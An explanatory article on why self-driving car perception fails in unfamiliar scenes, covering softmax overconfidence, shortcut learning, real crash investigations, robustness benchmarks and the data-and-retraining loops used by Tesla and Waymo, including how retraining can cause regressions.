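# Self-driving cars in unfamiliar scenes: why their vision fails and why a fix can cause new failures

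## How a self-driving car recognises its surroundings, and what makes a scene unfamiliar

An automated vehicle uses sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of a human driver. Its perception system turns sensor readings into a description of the road, signs, signals and other road users. Perception systems now consist largely of neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to recorded driving. These networks work well on scenes that resemble the recordings, but on other scenes they may miss an object, report one that is not there, or put an object in the wrong category.

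A developer who finds such an error often trains the network further on examples of that scene. The extra training changes numbers that the network's correct answers also depend on, so it can cause new errors. This raises the questions of why networks misread unfamiliar scenes, why repairs can do harm, and how to tell whether a particular repair has done so.

### From sensor readings to a driving path

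Waymo (2024), a US company that runs a driverless taxi service, listed 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radar units on its sixth-generation system, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres. A lidar unit sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each reflecting point. Many pulses together produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which a stop sign appears as a small flat plate on a post. The cameras supply the sign's colour and lettering. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects that reflect its radio waves, even in rain and fog, but it adds little for a stationary sign. The Cybercab, a robotaxi from the carmaker Tesla, has eight cameras and neither lidar nor radar. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, points out that cameras are passive sensors, which emit nothing and depend on the available light.

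Software has to prepare the raw readings before any network can use them. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a step that filters the readings, aligns them in time and position and, if the car has several kinds of sensor, fuses them. Next comes detection, in which a network marks the region that contains an object, usually with a rectangle (a "bounding box"). Classification assigns the object to one of a fixed list of classes, here "stop sign", and localisation places it relative to the car. Tracking then links detections from successive moments, so that the car treats the sign in one camera frame and the next as the same object.

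The remaining stages determine what the car does. Prediction forecasts how other road users will move over the next several seconds, such as whether the van on the side road will pull out. Planning computes a path and a speed that will stop the car at the line, and control converts these into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

A detailed map can help. Waymo maps each area, down to the stop signs, before it operates there. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the map as another input alongside the sensors, which leaves more onboard computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The sensors can also correct one another. In Waymo's (2021) example of sensor fusion, a camera picks up a stop sign, and lidar can help establish that it is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar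 helps because its point cloud contains no plate on a post, even though the octagon looks right in the camera image.

### Modular and end-to-end designs

A modular system is built as a chain of separate stages, or modules. Engineers can develop each module separately and, when the car makes a mistake, look for the one that caused it. One drawback, described by Kapse (2026) in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, is that errors pass from one module to the next, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Modules also discard information. A detector typically passes on only a bounding box and a class label, so a planner that receives "stop sign, 40 metres ahead" cannot distinguish a sign on a post from a sign on a poster.

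A pure end-to-end design replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor readings into steering and acceleration, or into a path for the car to follow. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain that developers train the whole network jointly, so an error in the final output leads to adjustments throughout it. The car can stop at a stop sign without any part of the network producing the label "stop sign", because the drivers in the training recordings stopped at similar scenes. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that Tesla changed to a single network in 2024, with version 12 of its driving software. Tesla's *AI & Robotics* page lists 48 networks, including some that detect objects and estimate depth, but that description may be older than the change.

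The two designs overlap more than their names suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system whose components are trained together and exchange learned numerical representations, as in an end-to-end design. The system also produces explicit objects and attributes, which a separate validation layer can use to check the proposed path. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov argued in an interview, recounted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "end-to-end" refers to how a system is trained rather than how its parts are arranged. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats the term as having more than one meaning.

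For finding and fixing errors, the main difference between the two designs is what an engineer can inspect. If the system produces an explicit list of objects, the engineer can compare it directly with what was on the road. With a pure end-to-end network, the engineer has only the path and must work out whether the car failed to stop because of the sign, the glare or something else. Both designs depend on trained networks.

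### How training works, and why a classifier always has an answer

A classifier, which sorts images into classes, is the simplest case. Engineers gather a large set of images and attach the correct class to each. The network combines the pixel values of an image with its adjustable numbers, its weights, to compute one raw score per class. A formula known as the loss then measures the error: it is small if the correct class has a high score relative to the others, and large if it has a low one. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times over different batches of images. For N training images, the quantity it reduces is

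average loss = (1/N) × [loss(1) + loss(2) + … + loss(N)]

All the classes share most of the weights, so an adjustment that improves the score for stop signs at dusk may also shift the scores for cyclists or brake lights. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that reducing the probability of error over all samples does not constrain what the model does with a specific one. For example, an adjustment that makes the results better for ten images and worse for one can still lower the average error.

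Raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. To convert them into something that resembles probabilities, most classifiers apply the softmax function. With K classes and raw scores s(1) to s(K), the output for class j is

p(j) = exp(s(j)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

The formula divides each exponential by the sum of them all, so the outputs add up to one for any input. This assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) calls a "closed world assumption".

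Suppose a classifier with three classes receives an image of a kangaroo standing upright. It might give raw scores of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car.

| Class | Raw score | Exponential | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |
| Cyclist | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Car | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| Total | | 58.3 | 100% |

The system classifies the object as a pedestrian with 94% confidence. A sharp photograph of a real pedestrian with raw scores of 9, 6 and 5 would give the same percentages, because only the differences between the scores affect the result. The percentages therefore don't reflect whether the evidence for all three classes was strong or weak.

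In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why a network can give an unfamiliar object a high score. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars may confidently class a dog as a truck if some of the dog's features match those that separate trucks from cars, because nothing in its training depended on telling dogs from trucks. They also examined adding a class for "none of these" and concluded that it does not address the problem. Many object detectors do without softmax and compute a separate yes-or-no score for each class, so all the scores can be low at once, but a kangaroo can still score highly as a pedestrian.

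A low score is also ambiguous. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a picture that contains both a cat and a dog. A cat-or-dog classifier returns 50% for each, which looks like doubt, even though it may have found strong evidence of both animals. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that softmax scores separated correct answers from errors, and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, better than chance, but were a misleading measure of confidence when taken alone.

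### Three ways for a scene to be unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data the model was trained on, and out-of-distribution if it does not. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) formalises this by defining a new observation x with correct label y as a "corner case" when P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training data. The definition depends on what the training set contains, not on how strange the scene would look to a person. Schmidt and colleagues note that one earlier catalogue counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, while BMW and Daimler sell systems that drive the car only in traffic jams. By the same definition, fog stops being out-of-distribution once the developer adds foggy images to the training set, although the model may still make mistakes in fog.

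The simplest kind of novelty is a change in appearance. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that turns into a westward street at sunset and is blinded by the sun. The classifier has a class for the stop sign at the end of that street, but glare has changed the pixels. This is called covariate shift, which means that the inputs change while the labels remain valid. A network trained on daytime images has the same problem when it is used at night.

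Semantic shift occurs when a scene contains an object that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. Another example from Breitenstein and colleagues is a bear standing in an otherwise ordinary street. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses a kangaroo, since training sets for driving consist mostly of common urban objects. A classifier without a class for bears cannot label one correctly, however good the image, though the driving system might still avoid the animal if another part of it detects an obstacle.

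A scene may also consist entirely of familiar things in a new arrangement. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) describe a lorry carrying traffic lights, which some Tesla drivers have met on the road. A detector that reports the lights is arguably correct, because they are real traffic lights. Lorries and traffic lights are both familiar, but the training data lacked traffic lights that were being carried as cargo and were not controlling a junction. Elhafsi and colleagues add that even a perception model with perfect estimates of its own uncertainty could report a sign pictured on a billboard without treating it as unusual.

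According to Schmidt and colleagues, whether such a scene counts as out-of-distribution for the detector depends on how much the model relies on location. If it does rely on location, a known object in an odd place may behave like an unknown one; otherwise, the object is no harder to detect than usual. In a modular system, though, accurate detection may cause more trouble, because the detector then passes the planner a confident, correct detection of a traffic light that the car should ignore.

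### Rare scenes, repairs and regressions

Driving has a long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this at Waymo in *WOD-E2E*. They searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for unusual scenes, such as complicated construction zones, animals or furniture on the road. Automated rules and AI models kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or about 320 miles in every million. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so at that rate it would encounter such scenes every week.

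The figure depends heavily on the cut-off used. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a dataset whose makers ranked situations by frequency and counted everything beyond the most common 80% as the long tail. Because 88% of scenarios were recorded in daylight, this rule places all night driving in the long tail.

Developers can try to fix each scene from the tail that the network misreads, and each fix produces a new version of the network. An update causes a regression when it breaks behaviour that was previously correct. Tesla lists preventing regressions as one purpose of its testing tools. For classifiers, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call an input a negative flip if the old model got it right and the new model gets it wrong. An input that goes from wrong to right is a positive flip.

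Overall accuracy doesn't show how many images a model update corrected and how many it made wrong. If the old model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and the new one 920, the update may have corrected 20 images and made none wrong, or corrected 60 and made 40 wrong. Those 40 are negative flips. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all test inputs, which is 4% in the second case.

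## How vision systems misread unusual light, signs and objects

To fix a misreading, a developer has to work out what in the image the network responded to, which is often something other than the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces failures in image recognition, language and medicine to shortcuts, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but not everywhere. A network can learn any rule that gives right answers on the training data, including one that depends on a shortcut.

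### How shortcuts arise

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. On pictures where location no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than random guessing.

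At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same right answers, so neither the training loss nor a test set with the same layout can separate them. The network's design also matters, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used location in this way.

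Most pictures of cows contain grass, so a network can score well at recognising cows by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach, and one that labelled a green hillside without animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans, but it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example from a metal token on the scan. It then used how common pneumonia was at that hospital to make its predictions, and it did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

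Both kinds of error occur on the road. The network can miss a real object when the usual cue is absent, as with the cow on the beach, or detect an object that is not there when the cue appears by itself, as on the hillside. A car may hit a lorry it has missed, or brake hard in front of other traffic because it mistakes a stop sign on a poster for a real one.

Geirhos and colleagues doubt that larger datasets remove shortcuts, because many shortcuts come from real regularities. Cows do mostly stand on grass, so a dataset a hundred times larger will still mostly show them there. A network may also use several shortcuts at once. The evidence for shortcuts comes largely from research networks, and outsiders can rarely run the same experiments on a carmaker's system. After a road incident, the public usually learns only what the car did and sometimes which labels its software produced, so a shortcut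 may be a plausible explanation but is seldom proven.

### Glare, darkness and flashing lights

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry's trailer as the lorry turned left across the road near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and controlling the speed. Tesla's explanation was that the trailer's white side did not stand out against a bright sky. A camera network finds outlines from differences in brightness and colour between neighbouring pixels, and here those differences were small.

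Poor contrast was only part of the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a vehicle crossing its path. The car also had radar, but Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the radar software ignored anything resembling an overhead road sign, so that the car would not brake for signs. The NTSB accepted that the car's perception missed the trailer, but its 2017 report gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods.

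The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is also investigating crashes in poor visibility. It opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes involving Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, which still requires the driver to watch the road. The conditions of concern include sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. The count has since risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and six more are under review for a possible link, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*.

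According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), an engineering analysis began on 18 March 2026. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the stage that typically precedes a recall and gives an estimate of 3,203,754 vehicles.

In each crash, NHTSA is looking at whether the perception software failed to detect what was ahead and whether a separate program, Tesla's degradation detection system, failed to detect poor camera visibility. Tesla began using the second program when it switched from cameras and radar to cameras alone, according to FOX 13 Seattle. NHTSA (2026) says it is focusing on whether the system can detect degraded visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond.

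NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, still describes a "potential failure" to warn drivers and asks for more information, although Electrek writes that the agency has found that the system fails to do so. Tesla has meanwhile updated the software to address poor visibility, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine known crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

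Light can also produce phantom objects. In July 2021 a Tesla owner posted a video in which his car repeatedly showed the moon on its display as an amber traffic light and slowed down. The moon was low, yellowish and straight ahead. It was also a plausible size, since a standard US signal lamp, about 30 centimetres across, looks as large as the moon from roughly 34 metres away. Unlike the moon, a real lamp grows in the image as the car approaches, but a network that relies mainly on colour and shape does not use that difference. The video suggests a perception error, although no official investigation has confirmed the mechanism.

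Flashing lights add a further difficulty because they change the image from one frame to the next. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) examined whether the emergency lights had also affected detection. They fitted red and blue lights to a white Honda Civic and filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran four publicly available object detectors on every frame.

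The detectors recognised the car with steady confidence scores above 0.9 when the lights were off, but with the lights on, three detectors' scores fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in some frames. One detector gave a score of 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The cause was lens flare, in which light scatters inside the camera and changes the pattern of light and dark across the car's image. A detector normally reports an object only if its score exceeds a threshold. If that threshold were 0.5, the parked car would disappear from the list of detected objects and reappear as the lights flashed.

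Feldman and colleagues saw the effect mainly in the dark, and in footage from several makes of driver-assistance camera. Tracking software did not prevent it. Methods for removing flare made the pictures cleaner but did not improve detection much, and were too slow for a moving car. The researchers showed that flashing lights can make common detectors fail, but they had no access to the detectors inside Tesla's cars, so they could not determine whether this happened in the 16 crashes. NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems responding wrongly to emergency lights in some circumstances.

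Their proposed repair removes the flare and runs a fine-tuned copy of the detector on the cleaned image, while the original detector still runs on the untouched image. A final step combines the two sets of detections. This keeps any object that the original detector found, but the fine-tuned copy could still add phantom ones. On two of the detectors, the average confidence for cars rose by 0.20.

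### Signs and signals that do not apply

A detector can correctly identify a stop sign on a billboard or a traffic light on a lorry, but the car may still be wrong to obey it. In a single camera image, size does little to distinguish a printed sign from a real one, because a printed sign three metres wide at 120 metres looks as large as a real sign 75 centimetres wide at 30 metres. If every stop sign in a network's training data is on a post, the network can learn to recognise stop signs without learning to check for the post.

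When a car follows a lorry carrying traffic lights, the lights stay at about the same distance, so the car never reaches the junction they seem to belong to. The known cases of both errors come from drivers' videos, and no official investigation has established which part of the system was at fault.

If a car ignored every sign and signal missing from its map, it would avoid the billboard error and could avoid many similar ones, but it might also miss a sign held by a road worker. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* that stop signs appear without warning at roadworks and near school buses, and that the car's map may be out of date.

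Deliberately altered signs can produce the same wrong labels, but the risk is harder to estimate. A developer can use the weather and the road layout to estimate how often a car will meet sun glare. An attacker, however, can search for the pattern that most disturbs a particular network, print it on a sticker and put it on a sign of their choice, so past accident rates are a poor guide to the danger. Feldman and colleagues make the same distinction for emergency lights. A patrol car may happen to be parked ahead, or someone may switch on such lights to confuse a passing car. Tesla told them that its reward scheme for reported flaws excludes adversarial changes to the environment, a reply that addresses only the deliberate case.

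### Changing labels and misjudged movement

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, and she was not at a pedestrian crossing. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB reconstructed how the software classified her during that time.

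| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
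| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

A person pushing a bicycle has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, and Uber's system never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. The wrong labels did most of their harm by disrupting the prediction of her movement. Software estimates an object's speed and direction from its successive positions, but Uber's system stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever its label changed, so the prediction restarted with almost no data each time. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and a system that used all her positions could have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

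The labels also determined which movements the system considered. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along a lane, and it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed the car to delay braking for one second after it detected an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. That delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the car struck her at 39 mph.

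In its 2019 report, the NTSB said the probable cause was that the car's safety operator failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. It also found that the system had tracked Herzberg until the crash but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. Those were faults in perception and prediction, and the one-second delay was a fault in planning. Retraining the classifier on people with bicycles might have kept the label stable, but the system would still have discarded the past positions of the next ambiguous object.

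Two Waymo recalls in 2024 involved errors even further removed from recognition. In December 2023, two of the company's driverless cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, which faced backwards and sat at an angle across a turning lane and a traffic lane. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. Vehicles usually move in the direction they point, but this pickup did not. Both cars ran the same software and made the same mistake. Waymo recalled the software on 444 vehicles in February 2024.

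In May 2024 an empty Waymo car was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it drove into a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The pole stood at road level with no kerb in front of it. Waymo recalled 672 vehicles in June and identified two faults. The software had given the pole a low damage score, which rates how serious it would be to hit an object, and the map did not mark the hard edge of the road. Waymo therefore attributed the crash to planning and the map. The software had evidently detected the pole, since it had scored it, so training it on more pictures of poles would have targeted the wrong part of the system. Waymo has since also issued recalls over school buses and road closures.

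### Measurements from 2026

Crashes show that these failures happen, but too many things vary at once to show how much each condition contributes. Researchers can vary one condition at a time in a simulator. Vassilev and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, simulated a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. They asked whether five publicly available detectors would recognise the sign in time for a comfortable stop. For a speed of s kilometres per hour, a reaction time of r seconds and a friction coefficient f, they calculated the stopping distance in metres as

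stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

At 30 mph, with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on a wet road. The test distance was 25.55 metres, and the five detectors had to reach an average score of at least 0.75 by that point.

The first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather, more obstructions and altered signs. Fog and sun height had the largest effect among the weather conditions. The detectors passed easily on a clear day with nothing in the way. Vassilev and colleagues describe several of the failures in detail.

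| Simulated scene | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally passed 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | About 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | Near 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | About 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Low sun, dense fog, altered sign | About 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |
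| Low sun, heavy rain, fog, tree partly hiding the sign | About 0.70 | About 8 m |

The ambulance alone accounts for most of the delay in the first three scenes, and rain or darkness adds only another metre or two. The scores also rose and fell as the car approached the sign. On the rainy night, the average score reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres and dropped to 0.55 three metres later, although the sign was getting larger in the image. If the car had begun to brake, such a drop could have led it to stop braking.

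Two drives with a real car gave similar results. In each, a person standing in front of the sign hid part of it. At 10 mph, the average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was 10 metres away, then recovered just before the stopping distance. At 25 mph, the score was still close to zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the sign at that point, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the error.

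The test was strict about missed signs, since if one detector missed the sign, the other four had to average about 0.94 for the group to pass. But it was lenient about rain, because the rainy scenes used the stopping distance for a dry road. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs rather than driving data, and worked without lidar or a map. Vassilev and colleagues don't give the share of scenarios that failed, so their results rank conditions but don't provide a failure rate for any car on the road. The study also provides little evidence about glare, because the scene they describe as having severe sun glare places the sun 10 degrees below the horizon. That is the lowest sun position in the first set, where it represents night.

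*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides real driving footage for testing the effects of glare and other camera problems. Aher filmed roads in Michigan on two days in April 2026 and selected ten clips of about four seconds each. He applied 12 corruptions separately to every clip, including fog, glare, motion blur and droplets on the lens, at five levels of severity. Each of the resulting 600 clips is aligned pixel for pixel with its clean original, so any difference in a detector's output must come from the corruption.

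Aher has not published detection scores for these clips, but he tested a network that estimates the health of the camera image on a scale from 0 to 1, a task close to that of Tesla's degradation detection system. He derived the correct values from the type and severity of the corruption he had applied. Over all 610 clips, the correlation between estimated and correct values was 0.339, where 1 would be a perfect match. The network rated clean clips at 0.380 on average and corrupted ones at 0.283, a gap too narrow to be a good basis for a warning. Its estimates tracked underexposure well, with a correlation of 0.77, and glare moderately, at 0.56, but for sensor noise the correlation was slightly negative. A test of one weak network on ten short clips cannot establish how well a carmaker's monitor would perform, but it does show that noticing a degraded image is itself a recognition problem,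 and that a network that recognizes darkness may still miss noise.

Markings on the road can mislead a network even when the image is clear. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, studied 14 such effects, including tyre marks, repaired cracks, wet reflections and the shadows of railings. Sunlight through a railing can cast bright parallel lines on the asphalt that closely resemble lane markings. The team built the scenes in a simulator, trained seven lane detectors on 40,000 images without illusions, and tested them on 50,292 images of original and altered scenes.

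A point on a lane line counted as correct if it lay within 20 pixels of its true position. On average, the share of correct points fell by 5.27 percentage points when illusions were present. The stricter F1 score, which counts a lane as found only if more than 85% of its points are correct and is lowered by both missed and phantom lanes, fell by 10.49 points. Shadows reduced the share of correct points most, by 7.20 percentage points, while reflections reduced the F1 score slightly more than shadows did. The mildest illusions lowered the share of correct points by 2.51 percentage points and the strongest by 19.07.

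Small average losses can still put a car off course because a steering system acts on every error. Zhang and colleagues connected OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system used on real cars, to the simulator. In scenes with road damage, 92.31% of frames led to a sideways deviation of more than 0.285 metres within 2.5 seconds. LMDrive, a research system that combines images with a language model, deviated in 77.5% of cases with illusions and 11.25% of cases without them.

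They also drove two small robots around a model road, with shadows from adjustable lamps and textured patches for road damage. One robot completed 32 of 40 runs on the plain road and 9 of 40 with illusions. The other completed 23 and 4. These rates don't carry over to full-size cars, because both robots were unreliable even without illusions and the first steered by a simple rule based only on the position of the lane centre in the image. The comparison does show why a five-point drop in lane accuracy is a poor guide to safety. The errors gather in particular stretches of road, and a car has to get through every stretch.

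## The view that more driving data and retraining will close the gaps

Many misreadings come from scenes that were rare or absent in the training data, so a developer can collect more of those scenes and train on them. In January 2026 Musk wrote that safe driving without supervision would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Waymo says its own cycle of collecting data and retraining lets a driverless system "systematically address the long tail of driving scenarios".

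The two companies disagree about how much this cycle can achieve alone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety requirements at the scale at which it operates. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants for the industry also favour a company with a long head start.

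Tesla relies on the cycle more heavily. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI team, argued for it in a conference talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He said that developers often face a "whack-a-mole problem", in which fixing one thing breaks another. His solution is to train one network on all the data, with enough capacity to improve on everything at once. Old scenes stay in the training set, so a change that worsens performance on them raises the loss. But training reduces only the average loss, so performance on some old scenes can still get worse. Elluswamy accepted that developers need good evaluation to catch regressions before release.

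### The loop as Tesla ran it in 2021

In June 2021, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, explained the company's method at a conference (TechTalks, *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar*, 2021). Tesla was removing radar from its cars and needed a network that could judge the distance and speed of objects from camera images alone.

The loop began with triggers, rules that flag moments when the network may be wrong or the scene is likely to be difficult. Tesla's team developed more than 200 over four months. Some flagged disagreement between two cameras, or between a camera and the radar. Others flagged situations that engineers expected to cause trouble, such as tunnel entrances or cars with objects on top. The machine-learning newsletter Dynamically Typed suggested another such situation, a moving lorry with switched-off traffic lights on the back.

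If Tesla had added that trigger, any car in the fleet that met such a lorry could have saved a short clip, and one driver's odd sighting might have grown into hundreds of examples. Tesla labelled its clips offline, using networks too large and slow to run in a car. These networks could use both earlier and later frames to label each moment in a clip, and lights that have travelled a kilometre down the motorway clearly control no junction. Radar readings helped to check the labels, and people corrected the remaining errors.

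Tesla retrained the network on the enlarged dataset and then installed it in customers' cars in shadow mode. A network in shadow mode receives live camera images and makes predictions, but sends no commands to the car. Tesla compared its output with the older network's output, the radar data and the driver's behaviour, and used clips of the disagreements for the next round of retraining. According to Dynamically Typed, wrong predictions also became unit tests, which are fixed checks to run on later versions.

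The team repeated this loop seven times. The final dataset took up 1.5 petabytes and held one million ten-second clips, or about 2,800 hours of driving, with six billion labelled objects. Karpathy said the team kept repeating the loop until the network was "incredibly good".

Shadow mode lets a developer try a network on real roads without putting anyone at risk, but the results need interpretation. If the network would have braked and the driver did not, the driver may have missed something. Shadow mode also can't show what the network's decisions would lead to, because the network doesn't control the car. If it had steered slightly to the left, the car would have been in a different place a second later and its cameras would have recorded different images.

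When someone asked Karpathy whether software could create the triggers automatically, he answered that general triggers would not represent the network's actual errors, and that a person had to work out that tunnels, for example, were difficult for the network. The loop was therefore good at finding more examples of a known problem, but much less suited to finding one that no engineer had thought of.

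### What has replaced it

Tesla's switch to a single end-to-end network changed most steps of the loop. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy explained that the network no longer has to detect vehicles or road boundaries explicitly, though it can still output them for debugging. The recording of a human driver already contains the steering and acceleration the network has to learn, so engineers no longer need to draw a box around every car. They have to choose the recordings carefully, since a careless driver would supply bad examples.

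Tesla still uses triggers, along with small networks that look for particular scenarios. It also compares the model's predictions with what then happened. This comparison doesn't require anyone to name the scenario in advance, so it eases the difficulty that Karpathy described. It will still miss an error if events happen to match the prediction.

Choosing the right clips matters more than the total number of miles. Elluswamy estimated that 30 seconds of input to the network contains about two billion tokens, or small units of data. From these, the network has to produce only two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, it can easily learn to respond to a false cue, and his example was braking because tree branches are shaking. More recordings of the same kind may not remove such false associations, but adding deliberately chosen counterexamples, such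 as stop signs on billboards, can weaken them.

OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* goes further and argues that more ordinary driving dilutes the rare dangerous moments in a dataset. Elluswamy agrees that a random sample from the fleet would be mostly "boring highway driving". But a large fleet does record more unusual scenes for a search to find. If such scenes made up 0.03% of Tesla's driving, as they did in the Waymo logs that Xu and colleagues searched, then 10 billion miles would contain about 3 million miles of them.

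Tesla has since passed Musk's figure. Carscoops reported 10.03 billion miles driven with FSD engaged, 3.7 billion of them in cities, and noted that Tesla had still not delivered a version customers could use without supervision. The system had made progress, and by June 2026 Tesla was running taxis without a safety driver in Austin, Houston and Dallas, but 10 billion miles had not proved to be the threshold Musk suggested. Tesla also keeps only a small selection of the data from those miles, so the mileage doesn't show how much training data it has.

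Waymo's cars usually have no human driver whose actions could reveal a mistake, so the company uses an AI model called the Critic to search driving logs for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates a better alternative for each event and adds it to the training data. After retraining, the Critic checks in simulation whether the fix worked, and Waymo installs the new system in its cars after a safety review. A second training loop runs entirely in simulation and uses reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives rewards or penalties for the results.

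The Critic, the simulator and the driving system all derive from the same large model. This makes it easier to improve them together, but they may also share blind spots. If the underlying model mistakes a printed stop sign for a real one, the Critic could rate an unnecessary stop as correct. Reports from riders and local residents, which Waymo also feeds into the loop, could reveal such an error.

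### Large pretrained models

A fleet cannot collect data on scenes it has never encountered, but supporters of this view expect pretraining to cover some of them. In pretraining, developers train a network on huge and varied collections of images, video or text before they adapt it to driving. Kangaroos are missing from most driving datasets but common on the internet, so a pretrained network may already have learned features that distinguish a kangaroo from a pedestrian.

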